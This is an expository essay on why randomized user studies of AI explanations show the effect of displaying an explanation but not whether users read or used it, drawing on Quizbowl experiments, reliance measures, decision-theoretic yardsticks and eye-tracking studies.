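# Why user studies of explanations cannot show how much the explanation was used, and what eye tracking adds

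## The Quizbowl study that raised the question

An AI system that advises people often shows why it gave an answer, using material such as highlighted words, a retrieved passage, a heatmap over a scan, or a few sentences of reasons. Researchers call this material an explanation, and they often judge it by checking whether people make better decisions when it is on the screen. Better decisions don't show how much of the improvement came from using the explanation, because people may do well for other reasons without reading it.

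In the experiment reported in *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019), players answered trivia questions with a computer as their teammate. One question, shown word by word, asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. Twelve expert players answered it. Three of them could see a passage that the computer had retrieved about Thoreau and his unpaid tax, and all three correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before half the question had appeared. The earliest correct answer from a player without the passage came 72% of the way through. The passage seems to have helped, but nobody recorded whether the three players read it. They may have known the essay anyway, or they may have been more willing to answer early just because the computer seemed to have found something. Three players is also a very small sample, and although more data of the same kind would fix that,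 it would not show who read the passage.

### Exposure, attention, use and reliance

A typical user study of explanations keeps the AI system's advice constant and changes what comes with it. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), for instance, participants judged chest X-rays with advice from an AI system, such as "Pneumonia". Depending on the condition, the advice came alone, with a heatmap of the image, with a written explanation, or with both. The study measured whether people could tell right advice from wrong. A study like this estimates the effect of showing an explanation, which is the average difference in outcome between people assigned to see one and people assigned not to, however that difference arises.

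Several steps separate showing an explanation from the outcome, and they are easy to confuse. Exposure means only that the explanation was on the user's screen. Attention means that the user directed perception or thought to it, and where the eyes point is one imperfect sign of that. Use, a stronger claim, means that the decision depended on what the explanation said, so that different content would have changed the decision or at least its probability. In the poll-tax case, a player used the passage if a passage about some other essayist would have made that player answer differently or later. Reliance on advice means following the AI system's answer, which a player can do by copying the computer's top guess without looking at the reasons.

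Many people skip explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), online participants predicted whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option in one of the explanations, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent under five seconds on the explanation. The hidden instruction was a harsh test, because it was in the easiest case of the set, where the AI system agreed with what everyone had already chosen, and the researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well. Yet accuracy rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it. Final decisions that took under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, against 66.8% for those that took more than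 twenty, presumably because hard cases take longer. These figures include a group that got the suggestion without an explanation, so the rise is a gain from advice. It does show that people can improve with an AI system's help while reading very little of what it offers.

Some researchers check whether participants pay attention to an explanation rather than assuming they do. According to the survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), some studies put the explanation behind a button and record who opens it, others log the time spent on it, and two used an eye tracker. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) required participants to pick out the features that the AI system had highlighted before making a final decision. This ensures some attention, but only by forcing participants to read the explanation.

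What most studies measure is reliance on advice. The usual arrangement comes from research on human advisers, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts: a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and must decide what to do with it. If the judge answers once before the advice and once after, the two answers give several measures. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use two that suit choices between fixed options. The agreement fraction is the number of decisions that match the AI system's, divided by all decisions. The switch fraction is the number of decisions in which the user moved to the AI system's answer, divided by the number in which the two at first disagreed. For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives as

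$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Someone might estimate a town's population at 200,000, get an estimate of 300,000 from the AI system and settle on 260,000. That person has moved 60,000 of a possible 100,000, which is a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person kept the first estimate, and 1 means the person adopted the advice. The ratio becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is tiny. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes cases where the gap is below five units and limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. Its average weights are 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisers and 0.44 for a human expert.

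These formulas measure how much users follow the AI system. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) likewise define reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI system's recommendation, and they distinguish it from the ability to tell good signals from bad. The formulas measure even this imperfectly, because a user who agrees with the AI system may already have held the same view. Raees and Papangelis (2026) repeat this concern in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 studies. None of the formulas has a term for the explanation. A user with a weight of advice of 0.6 may have found the reasons convincing, or may have skipped them and trusted the machine. Using the explanation can also lower reliance, for example when a user sees that it rests on an irrelevant word and rejects the answer.

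### Three explanations and a buzzer

Feng and Boyd-Graber wanted to evaluate explanations (which they call "interpretations") by how much they improved human performance on a real task, with people who cared about doing it well. They did not set out to study attention. They chose Quizbowl, a trivia game that thousands of students play competitively. Each question is a series of clues, ordered from hard to easy, which players hear or see word by word. A player who thinks the clues so far are enough "buzzes", which stops the question, and must then answer. A correct answer earns ten points, and a wrong answer after an early buzz loses five. A good player therefore has to know a lot and also judge when their answer is likely enough to be right.

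The game suits a human–computer team because people and computers have different strengths. A computer can match a quotation against every book it has stored. People are better at chaining clues ("predecessor of the Queen who pardoned Alan Turing") and at wordplay. In the experiment, the human decided when to buzz and what to answer, while the computer revised its output every four words.

The computer was a simplified version of Qanta, a question-answering system built around a text-search engine. It searches Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions for the document most similar to the clues so far, and guesses that document's subject. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose this simple linear model over a neural network because they could see which words and documents produced a guess, whereas explanations of a neural network are approximations that may misdescribe it. They could then study whether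 an explanation helps people without worrying about whether it is faithful to the model.

The first of the three explanations was a panel to the left of the question that listed the computer's top ten guesses with their scores. In the paper's example, Congo River leads with 0.1987 and Zambezi follows with 0.1121. The scores are not probabilities, but a wide gap between first and second usually means a confident guess. The second explanation was evidence, which showed snippets below the question from the documents that best supported the top guess. The third was highlighting, which marked the words in the question that also mattered in the retrieved documents, so that a player could see whether the computer was using the right clues. When evidence and highlighting were both on, the matching words were highlighted in both the question and the snippets.

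Each of the three could be on or off, which gives eight combinations, including one with everything hidden. For every question, the software drew a combination at random for each player, favouring those the player had seen less often. A combination's weight was N minus the number of times the player had already seen it, where N was the number of questions divided by eight. With 160 questions, N is 20, so a combination the player had seen five times had a weight of 15 and an unseen one had a weight of 20. Each player thus served as their own comparison, which matters because skill varies so much in the game.

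With all three panels off, the player got no help from the computer. Switching on the guesses showed the player both the computer's answer and the scores meant to explain it, so a gain from that panel doesn't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the explanation. The evidence panel has a milder form of the same problem. In the poll-tax case, the snippet contains the name Thoreau, which is a strong hint at the answer even for a player who doesn't care why the computer made its guess.

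Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 experts through an online forum of Quizbowl enthusiasts and 40 novices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. All 160 questions were new to the Quizbowl community. The experts played against one another in real time, often with different panels on their screens. They could answer as many questions as they liked, with prizes for finishing the set. The novices played alone and had to answer at least 20 questions and end with a positive score. The researchers dropped players who had answered very few questions, then analysed 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

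These answers were spread unevenly across participants. Seven experts answered all 160 questions, and their 1,120 answers make up more than half of the expert data. The novices averaged twenty answers each, so a typical novice saw each of the eight combinations two or three times. The experts played in a live contest, while the novices did a paid task alone, so some differences between the groups may not come from skill.

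### What helped whom

To separate the effect of the explanations from other influences on the score, Feng and Boyd-Graber fitted a linear model that predicted whether an answer would be correct. Its inputs were the combination of explanations shown, the player, the question, the point at which the player buzzed and, for experts, two measures of the competition. Controlling for the buzzing point is awkward because the explanations themselves shift it. A positive coefficient for a combination means that players did better with it than the rest of the model would predict. The paper plots these coefficients but doesn't tabulate them, so the order of the explanations is safer to quote than the size of their effects.

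The most helpful explanation on its own was highlighting for experts and evidence for novices. Showing highlighting and evidence together helped experts by more than the sum of the two separate effects, but novices got no such extra benefit. Novices did worse with guesses and evidence together than the separate effects would suggest, and Feng and Boyd-Graber attribute such losses to too much information on the screen. Overall, experts' accuracy depended less on the explanations than novices' did, possibly because experts trusted their own answers more.

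The panels also affected how early people buzzed. Without help, novices waited much longer than experts. With explanations on, novices buzzed at about the same point as experts, but with lower accuracy. They got more questions right early, but they also buzzed on wrong guesses. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices were too trusting. Experts also answered correctly earlier, but they did not become significantly more aggressive. Highlighting sped people up the most in both groups.

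To read the evidence, a player has to look away while more of the question is still appearing. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts and novices differed because practised players know when it is safe to glance down. This is plausible, but the study recorded buzzes and answers, which don't show where anyone was looking.

In a second question from the expert games, the answer was Copernicus and the computer had guessed Copernicus. The screen showed both highlights and a snippet saying that a certain preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess and answered something else. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the word "not" confused them. If so, the players used the snippet and it hurt them. But they may never have looked at it, and the data would contain the same three wrong answers, so the data cannot show whether they used it.

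### The two missing quantities

Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge this problem in their limitations. When a player improves with an explanation on display, they write, they cannot tell "how much of that improvement comes from the player using that interpretation". They add that correlation does not imply causation. Their experiment can still support causal claims about the effect of displaying explanations, because it randomly assigned what each player saw. The caveat does apply to use, because the experiment did not randomly assign which players used which explanations.

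Feng and Boyd-Graber then name two missing quantities, which they call a single "key missing factor". The first is how much attention the player gave the explanation, and the second is "how much the decision is based on that". "That" could refer to the attention or the explanation, but either way the second quantity concerns what went into the decision. It differs from attention because a player can attend closely to something that makes no difference to the answer. They propose measuring attention with an eye tracker, a device that estimates where a person is looking, but suggest no instrument for the second quantity.

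An eye tracker would give them a sign of only the first quantity. Two players might each look at the Thoreau passage for two seconds, one finding the name there and buzzing, the other passing the time after already settling on the answer. Their gaze records would match, though only the first player used the passage. Highlighting poses a more basic problem because the highlighted words are part of the question. A player who looks at one may be attending to the highlight or simply reading, so gaze would be hardest to interpret for highlighting, the explanation that helped experts most.

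Feng and Boyd-Graber kept every panel in a fixed place to avoid confusing the players, but they feared that this gave the explanations "uneven exposure", with some getting less attention than others. In the terms set out above, exposure was even enough, since any panel that was turned on was on the screen, but the layout may have skewed attention. Highlights sit inside the text that a player has to read anyway, and evidence sits below it. Position might therefore account for some of the gap between highlighting and evidence for experts, who did better with highlighting. Showing every explanation in the same spot would work poorly, because highlights belong in the text they mark, and evidence is easiest to compare with the question when it is next to it. Feng and Boyd-Graber also worried that panels that appeared and disappeared from question to question might confuse people, and suggested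 warm-up questions or keeping one layout for several questions in a row.

They hoped to use the eye tracker mostly to improve the interface's design, by learning how much people look at each panel and when. If highlights turned out to be useful only when the computer's top two guesses had similar scores, the interface could show them only then to reduce clutter. In the longer term, they imagined software that automatically adjusts font sizes or the style of highlighting to raise the player's score. Gaze data would certainly help to find the panels that nobody looks at. It would be harder to tell from gaze whether highlights are useful in close calls, because people may look most when they are unsure, whether or not looking helps them.

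In their next experiment, *Learning to Explain Selectively* (2022), Feng and Boyd-Graber kept the computer's best guess on the screen in every condition with a human player, "to better isolate the effect of the explanations", so the comparison no longer mixed advice with explanation. They also built a program that chose which explanations to show for each question and learned from the scores that followed. With expert players, it ended up favouring question highlights, then evidence, then the list of alternative guesses, the same order they give for the 2019 study. It took about sixty questions to reach this order and at first favoured the alternatives. Such a program learns which displays tend to precede good scores without needing information about whether players read them, and the paper describes no eye tracking.

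Boyd-Graber's group returned to Quizbowl in a later study (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). *AI, Take the Wheel* paired 23 experienced players with 16 AI agents in live tournaments. In one phase of the game, each team settled on its own guess, then saw the guesses, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. To find out why teams revised their guesses, one researcher reviewed the video recordings and noted what the players cited as they deliberated. Agreement between the AI agents accounted for 54.8% of the decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, and explanations for 4.4%. In one of the decisions attributed to an explanation, a player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", and the team switched to System 1's answer, which was right.

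That comes closer to showing that an explanation was used than anything in the 2019 data. But people do not say aloud everything that influences them, and a team that cites the agreement of two agents may have read both explanations first. Gor and colleagues also found that explanations which referred to specific clues in the question were associated with 12% more appropriate switching, but an agent that writes better explanations may also be more confident or have had easier questions. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the design is observational and cannot establish causality, and that future studies should vary the quality of the explanations at random.

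## What randomly showing an explanation proves, and the case for stopping there

When a study assigns explanations at random, as Feng and Boyd-Graber's does, we can attribute the effect on people's results to showing the explanation. We still don't know how the explanation changed those results.

### Two outcomes, one of them never seen

Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. For one player and one question, let Z be 1 if the explanation is on the player's screen and 0 if it isn't, and let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The player has two possible results, Y(1) with the explanation showing and Y(0) without it. If a player would answer "Civil Disobedience" with the Thoreau passage on the screen and something else without it, then Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, and the passage made the difference. But nobody can check this, because the player sees the question only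 once and so produces only one of the two results.

Averages are easier. If chance alone decides who sees the explanation, the people who see it are, apart from luck, the same mix of strong and weak players as the people who don't. Their average score therefore estimates what everyone would have scored with the explanation, written E[Y(1)], and the other group's average estimates E[Y(0)]. The effect of showing is the difference:

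$$\text{effect of showing} = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

This formula doesn't include whether the person looked at or read the explanation. A third variable, M, is 1 if the person looked at the explanation (or, under a stricter definition, used it) and 0 otherwise. M lies between Z and Y, and the researchers don't set it, because the user chooses whether to look at what they put on the screen.

The effect of showing an explanation is also a net figure. A gain of six points could mean that the explanation corrected six answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or that it corrected twenty and spoiled fourteen. Both effects may have occurred in Quizbowl, since the poll-tax passage seems to have corrected answers and the Copernicus snippet may have spoiled some.

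The formula assumes that one person's result doesn't depend on what someone else sees. That holds for the Quizbowl novices, who played alone. But the experts raced each other, so if highlights help one player buzz first with the right answer, a rival can lose the question whatever the rival sees. This makes the expert results a bit harder to attribute to each player's own panels, even though the panels were shown at random.

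### Three worlds with the same result

Suppose a trial finds that accuracy is 60% without an explanation panel and 66% with it, in a sample large enough to rule out chance. Three different scenarios could produce this result, and in each of them 30% of users look at the panel.

In world A, the 30% of people who look gain 20 points and the rest gain nothing, so the average gain is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. In world B, looking does nothing, but everyone gains 6 points because the panel's presence makes them more careful. In world C, the lookers gain 34 points and the others lose 6, perhaps because the presence of a panel full of reasons makes them trust the computer and copy its answer without checking. The average gain is again 0.3 × 34 − 0.7 × 6 = 10.2 − 4.2 = 6 points.

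Someone who sees only the trial's result can't tell which world they are in. Counting the lookers doesn't help, because the count is 30% every time. It would be natural to go further and compare the lookers' scores with everyone else's. That can fail too, because people choose whether to look, and the choice may go with ability. Here is one way the numbers could fall:

| World | Lookers, without → with panel | Others, without → with panel | Everyone |
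|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% → 80% | 60% → 60% | 60% → 66% |
| B | 74% → 80% | 54% → 60% | 60% → 66% |
| C | 46% → 80% | 66% → 60% | 60% → 66% |

In this version of world B, the lookers were already stronger players, and in world C they were weaker players who looked because they needed help. With the panel on, lookers score 80% and the others 60% in all three worlds. The worlds differ only in what lookers and non-lookers would have scored without the panel. We can't get those scores from the control group, because its members had no panel and we can't tell which of them would have looked at one.

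### Why the buzzing point should stay out of the regression

A researcher who wants a cleaner estimate may be tempted to hold other things constant. That is safe for anything settled before the random draw, such as who the player is or how hard the question is. It is unsafe for anything the explanation can change. The buzzing point in Feng and Boyd-Graber's regression is a case of this, since the explanations moved it. (Their separate analysis of the buzzing point as an outcome is fine.)

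An invented example shows the damage. Without a panel, a player faces 100 questions and knows 40 of them well enough to buzz early, getting 36 right. The player waits on the other 60 and gets 24 right. With the panel on, the player still buzzes early on the same 40 and gets 36 right. The panel also makes the player confident enough to buzz early on 30 of the harder questions, and it raises accuracy on those from 40% to 60%, so the player gets 18 right. The player still waits on the remaining 30 and gets 12 right.

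| | Without panel | With panel |
|---|---|---|
| Early buzzes | 36 of 40 right (90%) | 54 of 70 right (77%) |
| Late buzzes | 24 of 60 right (40%) | 12 of 30 right (40%) |
| All questions | 60% right | 66% right |

The panel raised accuracy by six points and harmed no group of questions. Yet it seems to lower accuracy by 13 points among early buzzes and to have no effect among late ones. A regression that holds the buzzing point constant appears to compare similar questions but doesn't, because the panel changes which questions get an early buzz. Players without the panel buzzed early when they knew the answer, while early buzzes with the panel also include questions on which the player was unsure and got help.

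In the real data the distortion could go either way, and its size is unknown. It matters most for highlighting, which moved the buzzing point furthest. One remedy would be to refit the model without the buzzing point. Another would be to use the points scored as the outcome, since Quizbowl scoring already penalises a rash early buzz. Adding gaze data to such a regression creates the same problem, because whether a person looks at a panel depends on whether the panel is there.

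### The case for asking nothing more

None of this matters if the only decision is whether to turn the panel on. A hospital can put a heatmap on its radiologists' screens, but it can't make them study it. If only 30% of them would look, that low rate is part of the heatmap's overall effect at the hospital, and a trial that averages over those who look and those who don't accounts for it correctly. Drug trials often work the same way, comparing everyone who was offered a treatment, including patients who didn't take it, with everyone who wasn't.

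Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) gave this position its standard form in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They distinguish three ways to evaluate explanations. The cheapest uses no people and scores the explanation on a formal property, such as how few features it mentions. The second gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. The third, application-grounded evaluation, has real users do their real job, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and checks whether the job goes better. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that this is hard and expensive, but argue that it "directly tests the objective that the system is built for". They also propose a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. Feng and Boyd-Graber present their Quizbowl study as an application-grounded evaluation.

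There is evidence that studies can mislead when they make people attend to the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people 24 photographs of plates of food. In one experiment, participants predicted whether a simulated AI system would judge that fat made up more than a certain share of a plate's nutrients, a task that more or less forces them to study the explanation. In another, they made the judgement themselves and could use or ignore the system's recommendation and explanation. The explanations were either similar plates with known fat content or a list of the ingredients the system had recognised. Participants trusted and preferred the similar plates when predicting the system, but the ingredient lists when judging the food, even though the similar plates helped them catch more of the system's errors in that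 second task. A designer who relied on the first experiment would have misjudged what users of the real tool would like.

Buçinca and colleagues also had people think aloud as they made the decisions, and found that this may lead people to put in more effort than they otherwise would. So watching the decision process can change it, which is another reason to prefer counting right and wrong answers.

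I think the case is strong when the score captures what people want from the explanation. That condition is harder to meet than it looks, given Doshi-Velez and Kim's own account of why people need explanations. They argue that people need them when nobody can write the goal down completely, such as when a tester can't list every way a system might fail or when a notion of fairness is too abstract to put into code. An explanation could then help by exposing a problem that no one had thought to score. Neither an accuracy trial on questions with known answers nor an eye tracker would measure that benefit.

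### How much there was to gain

A bare effect of six points is hard to judge. It might be nearly all that an explanation could have added, or a small part of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, borrow a yardstick from decision theory. The researcher lists the possible truths and the possible actions, and assigns a payoff to each combination. Then the researcher calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do, one who knows exactly how each piece of information relates to the truth and always takes the best action on average. Call the ideal agent's expected payoff R∅ if it knows only how common each truth is, and R_X if it also sees all the features of the case. The difference,

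$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing,$$

is the most that the information in the case could add to that agent's payoff. The same idea appears in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), where the value of a signal is the amount by which it could reduce expected losses if someone used it optimally. Real people may get less out of it, because they misread the signal or give it the wrong weight.

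Guo and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, while doing no biopsy scores 0.5 either way. With real hospital data, Δ is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the agent's score when it treats every patient alike. That leaves room for an explanation to help. If Δ had been close to zero, there would have been little point in running the trial.

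In their framework, the ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from the case and the model's prediction, and the agent already has both and knows what they imply. Anyone who expects an explanation to help therefore assumes that people overlook information they already have. This fits a highlighted word in a question very well. It fits the Thoreau passage less well, because a player may never have heard of Thoreau's unpaid tax, whereas the ideal agent starts out knowing how every clue relates to the answer.

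People also know things already, so Guo and colleagues add a second yardstick. They collect people's decisions without the explanation and calculate the payoff the ideal agent could get if it saw only those decisions. The gap between that payoff and R_X measures the information that people haven't yet used. They then measure the effect of showing the explanation, in the same payoff terms, and compare it with the two yardsticks.

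People can leave much of the useful information they are shown unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a task whose cues included a flickering face. The AI system's predictions carried about 65% of the information value that anyone could have extracted, while people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their decisions carried about 30%, less than half of what the predictions alone contained. The AI system gave predictions without explanations in this case.

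Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps marking the words that influenced the model's output raised accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. Heatmaps marking random words raised it by 7 (95% interval 3 to 10). This last result looks a lot like world B, and it is why some researchers test placebo explanations.

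### Useless or unread?

Stopping at the effect of showing an explanation is hardest to defend when a trial finds no effect. The explanation may have had nothing to offer, or it may have been good but people skipped it. The buyer would leave it out in either case, but the designer needs to know which happened, because a useless explanation should be removed, while an unread one needs a better place on the screen.

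The best-known null result comes from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They noticed that earlier studies had reported gains from explanations only where the AI system was much more accurate than the people it advised. In those studies, anything that made people copy the system more would have raised their scores. They therefore chose examples on which the system and people were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI system alone scored 84%. People with AI help scored 89% without an explanation and 88% when the explanation highlighted words in the review. With about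 100 people in each group, none of the explanations did significantly better than the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks.

The explanations had effects that the overall average hides. Bansal and colleagues split the results by whether the AI system was right. This split is valid, unlike the one by buzzing point, because the system's answer was fixed before anyone saw the explanation. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the system's top answer helped people a little when the system was right and hurt them when it was wrong. If a system is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in accuracy when it is right is cancelled out by a loss of just over five points when it is wrong. For book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% over the confidence score when the system was wrong.

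It is less clear whether people read the explanations. Even unread highlights could produce the pattern on beer reviews by making the system look as if it had reasons. But what the highlights said may have mattered too. When the system was unsure, people agreed with it less often if the screen also highlighted words that pointed to the opposite answer. Either they took in the counter-argument or the second colour was enough to make them hesitate. Bansal and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI system. In the answers they coded, 42% of people explicitly mentioned using the explanation, and 22% said they had mostly ignored the system. One participant wrote, "I skimmed his highlighted words." Skimming is presumably common, and it is hard to classify as either reading or not reading.

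Guo and colleagues think they can explain the null result on the reviews without knowing who read what. They calculate that nearly all the explanations of the reviews added almost no information to what people's unaided decisions already contained, so a researcher who had done the calculation first would have expected little benefit. They recommend running a pilot without explanations to find out what information people are missing, then choosing an explanation that supplies it. This is good advice, but I don't think the calculation settles why the result was null. Guo and colleagues also say that an explanation can help people get more out of the text, and people who score 89% on unambiguous reviews still have 11 points to gain. An explanation with no new information could have directed some of them to a sentence they had overlooked.

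*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) reports a later experiment that included an explanation designed to be useful. The participants had experience of machine learning. In one task, they had to say which of two models was more likely to classify a picture correctly. One model detected buses and trains, and the other had learned from mislabelled pictures to detect cars. In the other task, they had to say whether a model would change its answer if part of the picture was blurred. Some participants saw ordinary saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the model. Others saw an "oracle" map that the researchers had drawn by simple rules so that it nearly revealed the answer.

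Even the oracle brought no significant improvement. On the choice between models, participants who had it throughout scored 75.6%, against 67.8% for those with no explanation. On the blurring task, the scores were 68.1% and 56.9%. These gains of about 8 and 11 points are larger than the effect in the three worlds, but the study was too small to distinguish them from chance, with a margin of around 10 points on each score. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed small improvements, but given these numbers, they could also have missed fairly large ones.

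The participants' own descriptions suggest a third possibility besides the explanations being useless or unread: some people looked at the maps and learned something true, but it didn't clearly improve their choices. When asked how the two models differed, 41.7% of those with the oracle mentioned that one model was wrongly picking out cars, compared with 16.7% of those without any explanation. On the blurring task, the explanations may have distracted people. Without them, 83.3% noticed the simple pattern that a "no bus or train" answer never changed after blurring, compared with 12.5% of those with the ordinary maps and 33.3% of those with the oracle.

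The decision-theoretic yardsticks can't separate these possibilities either, because they measure how much information people left unused but not why. Guo and colleagues include a case in which inattention can hardly be the reason. A language model, standing in for a human, judged whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. It received the whole text of each explanation, which listed up to five of the most important features found inside the other model. The first three features held nearly all the useful information. The judge's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five, well short of what the ideal agent could have gained from them.

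### The same explanation on a different screen

The effect of showing an explanation is specific to the screen, users and AI system tested. Suppose a designer moves the panel to a corner, and the share of users who look falls from 30% to 10%. If looking and not looking have the same effects as before, the panel now raises accuracy by 2 points in world A. In world B it still raises accuracy by 6 points, as long as people notice that it is there. In world C it lowers accuracy by 2 points, because 0.1 × 34 − 0.9 × 6 = −2. If the designer instead makes the panel more prominent and 60% look, it raises accuracy by 12, 6 and 18 points respectively. The original trial gave the same result in all three worlds, so we cannot use it to choose among these forecasts.

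Bansal and colleagues have some evidence that layout matters in practice. For the reviews, the AI system's highlights were in the text itself, and people more often reported starting from the system's answer. For the law questions, all the AI material was in a separate pane, and people more often reported solving the question first and then checking. The tasks also differed in other ways, since a law question took about a minute and a review about 17 seconds, so the difference can't be attributed to layout alone.

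The effect of an explanation also depends on how accurate the AI system is, even if the screen stays the same. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that two aids can raise accuracy equally, one by making people follow the AI system more and the other by making them overrule it more. In their running example, the system gives ten recommendations, of which seven are right. Suppose that, without an explanation, a user follows five of the seven right ones and overrules one of the three wrong ones, for six correct decisions. One explanation makes the user follow a sixth right recommendation. Another makes the user overrule a second wrong one. Both raise the total to seven, so a trial would find the same gain. Now suppose the company upgrades to a system that is right nine times in ten. If people follow right and wrong recommendations at the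 same rates as before, the first explanation adds about 1.3 correct decisions in ten, and the second about 0.3.

Someone who would measure only the effect of showing an explanation can fairly reply that researchers can run another trial. On a website with millions of visitors, that is cheap, and measuring attention would waste money. But for a tool that radiologists use on rare cancers, each trial may take a year, and the AI system will have changed again by then, so knowing why the first panel worked would be very useful.

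### What a before-and-after score credits

A before-and-after design compares people's first answers with their final ones, so it doesn't compare people with and without an explanation. In Gor and colleagues' Quizbowl tournaments, which used this design, 42.8% of the teams' first guesses were right according to the table of results (slightly more than a third according to the text), and 81.7% of the final answers were right. They describe the two-stage design as "isolating the causal effect of the AI on human decisions".

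A rise of almost 39 points is too large to be chance, and most of it surely comes from the AI teammates. But no team gave a second answer without AI help, so the rise also includes whatever the players would have gained from talking for longer. The first guess also didn't count towards the score, so the teams had less reason to work hard on it. Schoeffer and colleagues note that, in this kind of design, people who commit to an answer first may cling to it, and that many real decisions don't begin with an unaided answer.

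Even if the AI teammates caused the whole 39-point rise, it can't be credited to their explanations alone. Between its first and final answers, the team saw two AI guesses, two confidence scores and two explanations, and learned whether the two AI teammates agreed. The team could have gained much of the rise without reading either explanation. Copying one of the two AI teammates at random would have made it right 59.4% of the time, nearly 17 points above its first guesses. In about half of all cases, the players had no guess or no confidence in it, and they then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI guesses.

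Copying can't account for one small group of answers. In 5.5% of the cases where neither the players nor the AI teammates were right at first, the team still reached the correct answer. Perhaps a detail in an explanation reminded someone of it, or perhaps a few more seconds of argument did. To find out what the explanations added, Gor and colleagues would have to keep the guesses and confidence scores on the screen and hide the explanations on a random half of the questions. That would measure the effect of showing the explanations, but not how the effect came about.

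## The case for recording where users look

If a trial finds that an explanation didn't help, a designer can't tell from the scores whether people skipped it or read it to no effect. Researchers who favour eye tracking want to observe what users do between the explanation appearing and the decision. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues for recording gaze in studies of AI systems that help people interpret chest X-rays, because knowing whether users adopted the advice doesn't reveal how they processed it or whether they went back to the image to check. The paper treats gaze as an addition to the usual scores, not a replacement.

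Researchers who ask people what helped them can't assume that the answers reflect attention. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors who were prescribing drugs for a simulated patient with advice from an AI system. The doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not correlate with how often they looked at it. The ratings may still have been right, since a clear explanation may need only a glance. A sample of 19 could also easily miss a modest correlation. Thinking aloud produces a record during the decision, but Buçinca and colleagues found that it can change how people work, and Nagendran and colleagues add that it increases mental load.

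An eye tracker also collects data while the user works, without interrupting. Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance* that most measures of reliance on advice need an answer from the user, so they come too late to affect the decision. They hope to build software that estimates halfway through a task how far the user is relying on the AI system, then changes the display before the user decides. One of their measures of reliance is the share of time a person spends looking at the AI system's suggestion. Calling this reliance overstates what it measures, because a person can study a suggestion closely and reject it.

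### What a missing look rules out

Someone who never looked at a written explanation can hardly have used its contents, because people have to look directly at text to read it, as with a sentence about Thoreau's poll tax. The argument is weaker for explanations that people can take in with peripheral vision, such as a large red patch on a scan. If gaze records showed that the three Quizbowl players who answered early never looked at the passage, we could stop crediting its contents for their answers.

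Recording where users look helps most when a study finds no effect, because it can show whether people didn't read the explanation or read it and found it useless. If nearly everyone looked at the explanation, moving it is unlikely to help, and the problem is probably its content or what people can do with it.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), sixteen nurses and ward managers wore eye-tracking glasses while they considered an AI system's suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person saw six suggestions with a short explanation underneath, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without, in random order. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence barely differed. These results would also be possible if nobody had noticed the explanations.

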